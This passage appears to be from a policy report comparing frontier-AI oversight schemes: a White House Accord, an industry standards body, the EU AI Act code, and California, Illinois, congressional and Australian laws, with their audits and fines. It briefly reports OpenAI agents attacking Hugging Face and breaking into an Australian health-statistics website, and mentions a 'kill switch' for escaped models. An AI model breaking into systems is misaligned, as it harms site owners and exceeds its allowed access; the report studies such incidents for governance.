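Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Parts of it may also be enforceable under consumer-protection law, even though the signatories included no penalties. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC must show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

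The signatories wrote that the four layers would give their customers and the public confidence in the technology, which makes materiality easier to argue. The FTC would have a strong case against a company that advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when the auditor had never had access to them. It would have a much weaker case against a company whose controls turned out not to be "robust", since people can reasonably disagree about what that means. The December deadlines help because whether a company has an external auditor on December 31 is a yes-or-no question.

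Penalties usually come late because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. Instead, it seeks an order against the company and can ask a court for fines if the company breaks that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook settled and came under an order, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

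In 2025 the maximum fine was $53,088 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure to obey an order counts as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without an auditor required by an order could owe about $5.3 million. That is a small sum for a frontier developer, though the total can be much larger when a company has misled many people, as in the Facebook settlement.

The FTC also has to want to bring the case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC, as Duball noted. State attorneys general could sue instead, because state laws also prohibit deception.

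A developer that never signed the Accord has promised customers nothing under it, so failing to hire an auditor wouldn't be deceptive unless the developer had claimed to have one. The FTC could still sue it over other false claims, or over an unfair practice, meaning one that causes consumers substantial harm that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Because liability for deception depends on what a company has claimed, a cautious legal department has a reason to keep promises vague or advise against signing. A signatory can also withdraw publicly, and new customers would then have no promise to rely on.

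### A cartel, or a start?

Supporters of an industry body can argue that it could begin work quickly, because the companies have the money and technical staff and don't need to wait for Congress. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standard-setting and auditing, rather than a regulator controlled by the White House. The 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models gives that view some support, since a government order meant for foreign users also cut off Americans.

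Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has made the sharpest attack on the plan. On September 13 he accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails and wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting."

Hassabis's proposal partly addresses Gomez's objection. It would exempt models below the frontier, which should spare most start-ups, and put open-source representatives on the board. But smaller developers could still suffer if large customers demanded the Authority's approval from every supplier. Hassabis also assumed federal oversight, which could have checked whether a rule protected the public or the companies that wrote it. The three companies are now planning the body without that oversight, so Gomez's objection applies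 more strongly to their plan than to the original.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have a related complaint that they may get little say in the first standards the founders write, yet have to follow them later. Some standards could also be impossible for them to meet. Hassabis wants developers to help fix critical flaws found after release, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. This makes testing before release more important for open models, and it is also a good reason to include their developers before the rules are settled. If the founders excluded them and then wrote a rule that only closed models could meet, the founders could face the same antitrust trouble as the steel-pipe makers.

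Other critics think companies shouldn't police themselves at all. Stan reported that Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

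Defenders can reply that private standards may lead to public ones, as NERC's did for the electricity grid, although that took almost 40 years and a major blackout. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a quicker route. It responds to an offer AI companies had made at a meeting of the G7 group of wealthy democracies, and recommends that governments accept a common standards process but include themselves and civil society in it, and make the results enforceable. Companies would still contribute their technical knowledge to the standards but could no longer ignore them.

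### Who pays, what binds and whom it reaches

The plans differ most in what they could do to a company that breaks the rules:

| | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Not reported | Each company, for its own controls and auditor |
| What happens after a breach | At first nothing, later exclusion from the US market | Undecided | No agreed penalty, though a deception case is possible |
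| Does it reach non-members? | Yes, once testing is compulsory | Only if they agree or a law requires it | No |

A body paid for by three companies would be fragile. If the three paid equal shares and one resigned, the other two would each have to pay 50 per cent more to keep the budget the same. The Authority would therefore find it hard to discipline any of its founders. It could ask for several years' funding in advance or charge every company that wanted a model tested, but it couldn't make outsiders pay.

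The market ban in Hassabis's plan is the only strong penalty in the three plans, and it would cover both members that quit and companies that never join. It might also reach foreign developers. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why they would otherwise submit to American approval, and reported that China wants a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. But a Chinese developer with few American customers could skip the test and sell its model elsewhere.

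The Authority can't ban anyone from the American market by itself. Customers might refuse to buy untested models, and insurers might refuse to cover them, which could persuade companies that sell to banks and hospitals to join. A developer that gives its weights away would face much less of that pressure, and reaching it would take a public authority. California and the European Union already impose binding duties on AI developers, according to a comparison of national rules by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, as summarised by Biometric Update.

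## Laws that bind AI developers who have signed nothing

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is based elsewhere and has signed nothing. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document them, inform businesses that build on them, and keep a policy for obeying copyright law. Developers of the most advanced models, which the act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

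### A voluntary code under a compulsory law

These duties are fairly general, so independent experts wrote a more detailed code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to every developer of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models. Signing is optional, and Kroet (2025) reported that companies that signed still had to comply with the act itself.

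About 26 companies initially signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, without explaining the lower number. The 21 included five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI).

Meta, the sixth, refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list of signatories.

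Signatories can follow the code to show that they obey the act, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. They also sit on a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to consider a company's commitments under a code when setting a fine.

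A company that hasn't signed the code must prove by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the same legal duties. Meta has to do this for everything the code covers, and xAI for transparency and copyright. The Commission could reject the evidence either company prepares.

This changes the calculation that made Responsible Care so weak. In the earlier example, a chemical company ended up with 7.5 if it stayed in the association and obeyed the code, and with 8 if it left. Obeying the code cost 1.5. If the law had imposed the same cost on companies outside the association, a company that left would have ended up with only 6.5.

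According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signing is less voluntary when companies that refuse must find another way to persuade a regulator that they comply, but Meta refused and can still sell in Europe if it meets the law.

### General validity and fines

Article 56(6) of the AI Act lets the Commission approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It must do this through an implementing act, on which a committee of member states votes. This looks like the "extension of rules" mechanism in EU farm law, but it may be weaker. The farm regulation expressly binds non-members, whereas Article 56 doesn't define what general validity would mean for a developer that never signed. It could mean only that authorities throughout the EU must accept the code as evidence of compliance.

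The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the code is adequate, but this is a separate step from giving it general validity. In September 2026 the Commission still described the code as a voluntary tool, and its page on the code mentioned no implementing act. Using the power would probably matter less here than it does in farming. Meta already has to obey the AI Act, so general validity could at most require it to comply in the way the code prescribes.

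The Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the act's timetable, its power to fine these developers began on August 2, 2026. It has had that power for only four months, so it is too early to judge how strict it will be.

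European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen responded to the September debate about slowing AI development by promising to invite the main developers to talks, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). She wanted to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to "pace the frontier".

### California registers the auditors

California already requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, about the people who check AI companies.

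Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These are private auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and they must be independent of the companies they assess. They may charge those companies market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing a verifier for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or poor cybersecurity.

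The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that it does not require a company to hire a verifier or undergo an audit before operating in California. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could therefore show a jury its audit, but this might not help.

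The original bill offered a much bigger reward. Private bodies would have certified models, and the developer of a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In an injury lawsuit, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the injured person produced evidence that it hadn't. A later version would have created a state commission to write minimum and more advanced standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Neither idea was still in the bill when it passed.

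Dropping the presumption took away the best reason for a developer to hire a verifier, so developers may not bother to use the final law. It also made the law harder to abuse. A certificate that protects a company in court is worth a lot of money, and developers would have looked for whichever verifier gave one most easily.

SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups give the companies an official setting to discuss technical standards, but no permission to agree on release dates.

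AB 1405 is stricter, but it applies to auditors. From January 1, 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts AI audits in California that assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law must first register with the state. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for misconduct and refer it to the attorney general. Registration fees pay for the scheme.

The legislature weakened one of the law's safeguards before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer afterward therefore has a reason to be lenient.

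Independent investigations also cost money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and that METR used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. This arrangement is fragile because OpenAI could decline to supply credits for another investigation.

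California may go further. On September 18 Newsom ordered an expert group to recommend within two months ways to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. He also ordered the group to help the state work towards a "kill switch" for models that escape control.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

In 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a comprehensive safety law for frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws share a basic template. The main difference is that only Illinois requires an audit, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

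SB 315 places its strictest duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. They must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

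- The auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings.
- The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published.
- The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material departures, and assesses its internal controls.
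- Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

That is much more open than INPO's secret grades. The signatories of the White House Accord have also promised to use outside auditors, but Illinois can fine a company that doesn't hire one.

The audit's weak point is that the developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the rules for writing, publishing and obeying that framework, so a developer with modest promises could pass, as under Responsible Care. Illinois does add a penalty for breaking the framework, which makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable for as long as they stand. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must then publish the new version and its reasons within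 30 days.

SB 315 could also give private standards some legal force. Each framework must describe how the developer approaches "industry-consensus best practices". If the planned Standards Authority published a rule on testing and a developer wrote it into its framework, the Illinois attorney general could fine that developer for ignoring the rule, even though the Authority had no powers of its own. A developer that disliked the rule could leave it out, but its customers and critics could see the omission.

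Illinois's fines are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million. Illinois is probably relying more on publicity and on the trouble a bad audit could cause with customers, insurers and investors.

From January 1, 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. Developers of any size whose models exceed the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

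A different bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), was introduced in February 2026. It would have shielded developers from liability for critical harm they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Developers could also have met those conditions by agreeing to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements. This protection in American courts would have given companies a stronger reason to sign the European code than anything SB 813 offers.

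### Congress and the override fight

Congress could replace these state laws with a national one. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. It has three sponsors from each party (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill would require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verifiers, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

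In return, section 9(b) would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. On November 19 Trahan announced a version in which the federal rules would be a minimum, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. If Congress required an audit every two years, for example, Illinois could keep its annual one, which it probably couldn't do under the July version.

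The bill's prospects are uncertain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on December 1 that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan also wanted audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Democrats won both houses in November's elections and take control in January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

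Opponents of state AI laws have tried several other ways to block them. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on such laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. House Republicans later considered putting a ban in the annual defence bill but pulled back, according to Fox News' *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" laws.

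In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described the draft's federal requirements, including audits every six months, and its penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Even so, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

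Direct White House pressure on a state has worked at least once. In February the White House told a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then failed in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Supporters of a single national law argue that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different ones. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers AI laws of every kind. The argument for a single law is weaker for frontier safety, where three states have copied much of each other's text. Illinois also lets developers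 comply by following equivalent federal rules once the state has recognised them.

### Australia's six duties

Australia had a particular reason to act. In September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government website that reports health statistics. On November 10 his government announced that it would legislate for all frontier AI companies wishing to operate in the country. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties. Companies would have to:

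1. keep security controls in place throughout a model's development and use
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models
3. allow independent evaluation of those models
4. notify the government of incidents rapidly
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. That division resembles the one between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and INPO, except that both Australian bodies would be public.

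The government has published no draft law or starting date. It hasn't decided which companies count as frontier developers, what an evaluator may see, which incidents companies must report and how fast, or whether directors could face personal penalties. It also hasn't decided whether an incident report could be used to punish the company that filed it. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar worry about information that companies share with each other. Some protection would probably bring in more reports, but a reckless company shouldn't be able to avoid punishment just by reporting the incident first.

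The third duty would fill a gap that remains in Britain, where the UK AI Security Institute tests models before release only if developers agree. Anthropic chose not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1, which Fladgate called a first for a major model. Anthropic had helped to fund the institute's research and had supported outside testing for years, so even a company with a good record of volunteering may stop.

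### Nobody pays for the research

None of these laws makes developers pay for safety research that others can use. The EU's act, Australia's six duties and the reported contents of the FRONTIER Act include no such charge. Illinois charges every large frontier developer in proportion to the cost of running SB 315, and New York has a similar assessment, but that money pays for administration. The June draft in Congress would have given the federal AI standards centre $300 million of taxpayers' money over three years.

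Some proposals would commit far more of the industry's money, but not to a pooled fund for safety research. In 2025 Amodei suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue from their models, which the government would redistribute as AI displaced workers. In 2024 scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton urged large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. That would be a huge increase, but each company would choose its own projects and could keep the results to itself.

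A levy could use the Illinois system, in which the state already identifies the companies, publishes a list and bills them. Congress would be better placed than Illinois to impose the levy, because the Constitution lets a state tax only its fair share of a business that operates across the country.

A company might respond to the levy by cutting its own safety research by the amount it paid, so the law would need to prevent this. A levy on revenue would also miss developers that give their models away. A levy on the computing power used in training would catch more of them, but officials would find it harder to check than audited accounts.

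### Foreign models and free downloads

A government can bind a foreign company by setting conditions on access to its market. The EU AI Act covers any developer that places a model on the EU market, and most developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there before they do so. Illinois regulates anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part" in the state.

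How well this works depends on how much profit the developer makes in the market. Suppose a foreign developer earns $50 million a year in profit from European customers and compliance would cost $20 million. It would comply. If it earned only $10 million there, it would do better to leave, and the Commission would lose most of its power over the company. Europeans would still be at risk, because someone in a third country could use the model to attack a European hospital.

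A large market's laws can also protect people outside it. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so tests and safeguards that it adds for Europe are likely to benefit customers in Brazil. Paperwork it completes for Europe is less likely to help them, and a company can delay its European launch while it releases the model elsewhere.

Openly released weights are harder to control, even when the law covers them. SB 315 defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so a company that posts a model's weights for download is deploying the model. The EU act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to those with systemic risk. Regulators can therefore punish the original developer under either law, but they cannot retrieve the copies. A small firm that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model would also fall below the $500 million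 threshold in Illinois and never face an audit.

A foreign developer that gives away its model weights may have no revenue, offices or bank accounts in a country. It can then ignore the country's fines with little risk, and it has no use for a licence to sell there. Its model can still spread in the country through websites that host it for free.

Illinois may have a partial remedy. One of its penalties applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in the state without a current filing, which might include an American cloud company that offers a foreign developer's model to its customers. But the act never defines "large frontier model", and the penalty is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. It would not apply to somebody who runs a downloaded copy on their own computers in another country.
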